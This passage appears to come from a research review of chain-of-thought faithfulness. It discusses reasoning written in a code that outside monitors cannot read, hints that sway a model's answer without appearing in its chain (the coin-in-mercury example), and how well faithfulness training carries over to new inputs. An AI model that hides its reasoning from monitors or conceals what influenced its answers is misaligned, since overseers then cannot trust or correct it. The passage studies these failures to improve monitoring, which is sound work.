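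The reward also uses the model's own probabilities, so a chain written in a code that only the model could decipher would count as highly informative. An outside monitor would miss that information, a loss Anwar and colleagues call the information gap. The gap disappears if the model monitors itself, which fits an earlier finding that a model trained to write coded reasoning is its own best monitor. Anwar and colleagues expect the gap to be small for current models, which are not very good at hiding information in text. They think most monitors fail because they misjudge reasoning they can read.

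Blocking the direct route from prompt to answer has a similar weakness. Jia and colleagues stop answer tokens from reading the prompt, but those tokens can still read the model's internal representations of the words in the chain, which the model computed with access to the prompt. A hint could therefore reach the answer through these representations without appearing in the chain's words, much as filler tokens may support computation that they don't describe. The sufficiency measure offers some protection because it tests how well a separate model can predict the answer from the chain.

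A reasoning chain in ordinary English can also hide what influenced the answer. In an example from Zaman and Srivastava, a model was asked whether you can transport a coin along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, it wrote that mercury's high viscosity would hold the coin back, and it answered no. After a hint that a professor favoured the other option, it wrote that mercury's viscosity is very low, so the flow would carry the coin along, and it answered yes. The chain never mentions the professor. The hint may have acted entirely by changing what the model wrote about viscosity, so that information did flow from prompt to chain to answer. In that case, training for that flow would correct nothing, and a reader would still not learn why the model changed its answer.

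### Whether the gains carry over

Jia and colleagues have the most encouraging evidence that dependence can extend beyond the training task. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems without hints, once with ordinary training and once with CoT Gradient. On 1,000 test problems with wrong hints, the two models followed the hints about equally often. When the CoT Gradient model followed a hint, its chain contained the hint about 90% of the time, while the ordinary model came to mention hints less often. The two models were equally accurate without hints. The CoT Gradient model had never seen a hint in training, so it can't simply have learned to mention hints when they appear. The researchers compared only these two training methods at this scale, because the two masks required too much computation. They have not yet tested larger frontier models, long agentic tasks or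 subtler shortcuts.

Problem difficulty may limit such gains, since *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found consistently lower monitorability on harder test problems. Results can also vary with model size. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared GRPO with DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. GRPO did better on faithfulness measures in larger models but was less stable in smaller ones.

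The digit experiment shows that learned dependence can carry over very poorly to new inputs. When Geiger and colleagues trained the network only with swaps within the same position, 99.5% of swaps had the right effect on training images. On images with digits in new positions, only 16.9% did, slightly below the 20.6% for a network without any swap training. Dependence is guaranteed only for the pairs of inputs on which the loss is zero. Developers who train a model on altered arithmetic steps would therefore have to test it with other kinds of alteration, and on other kinds of problem, before relying on its chains in those cases.
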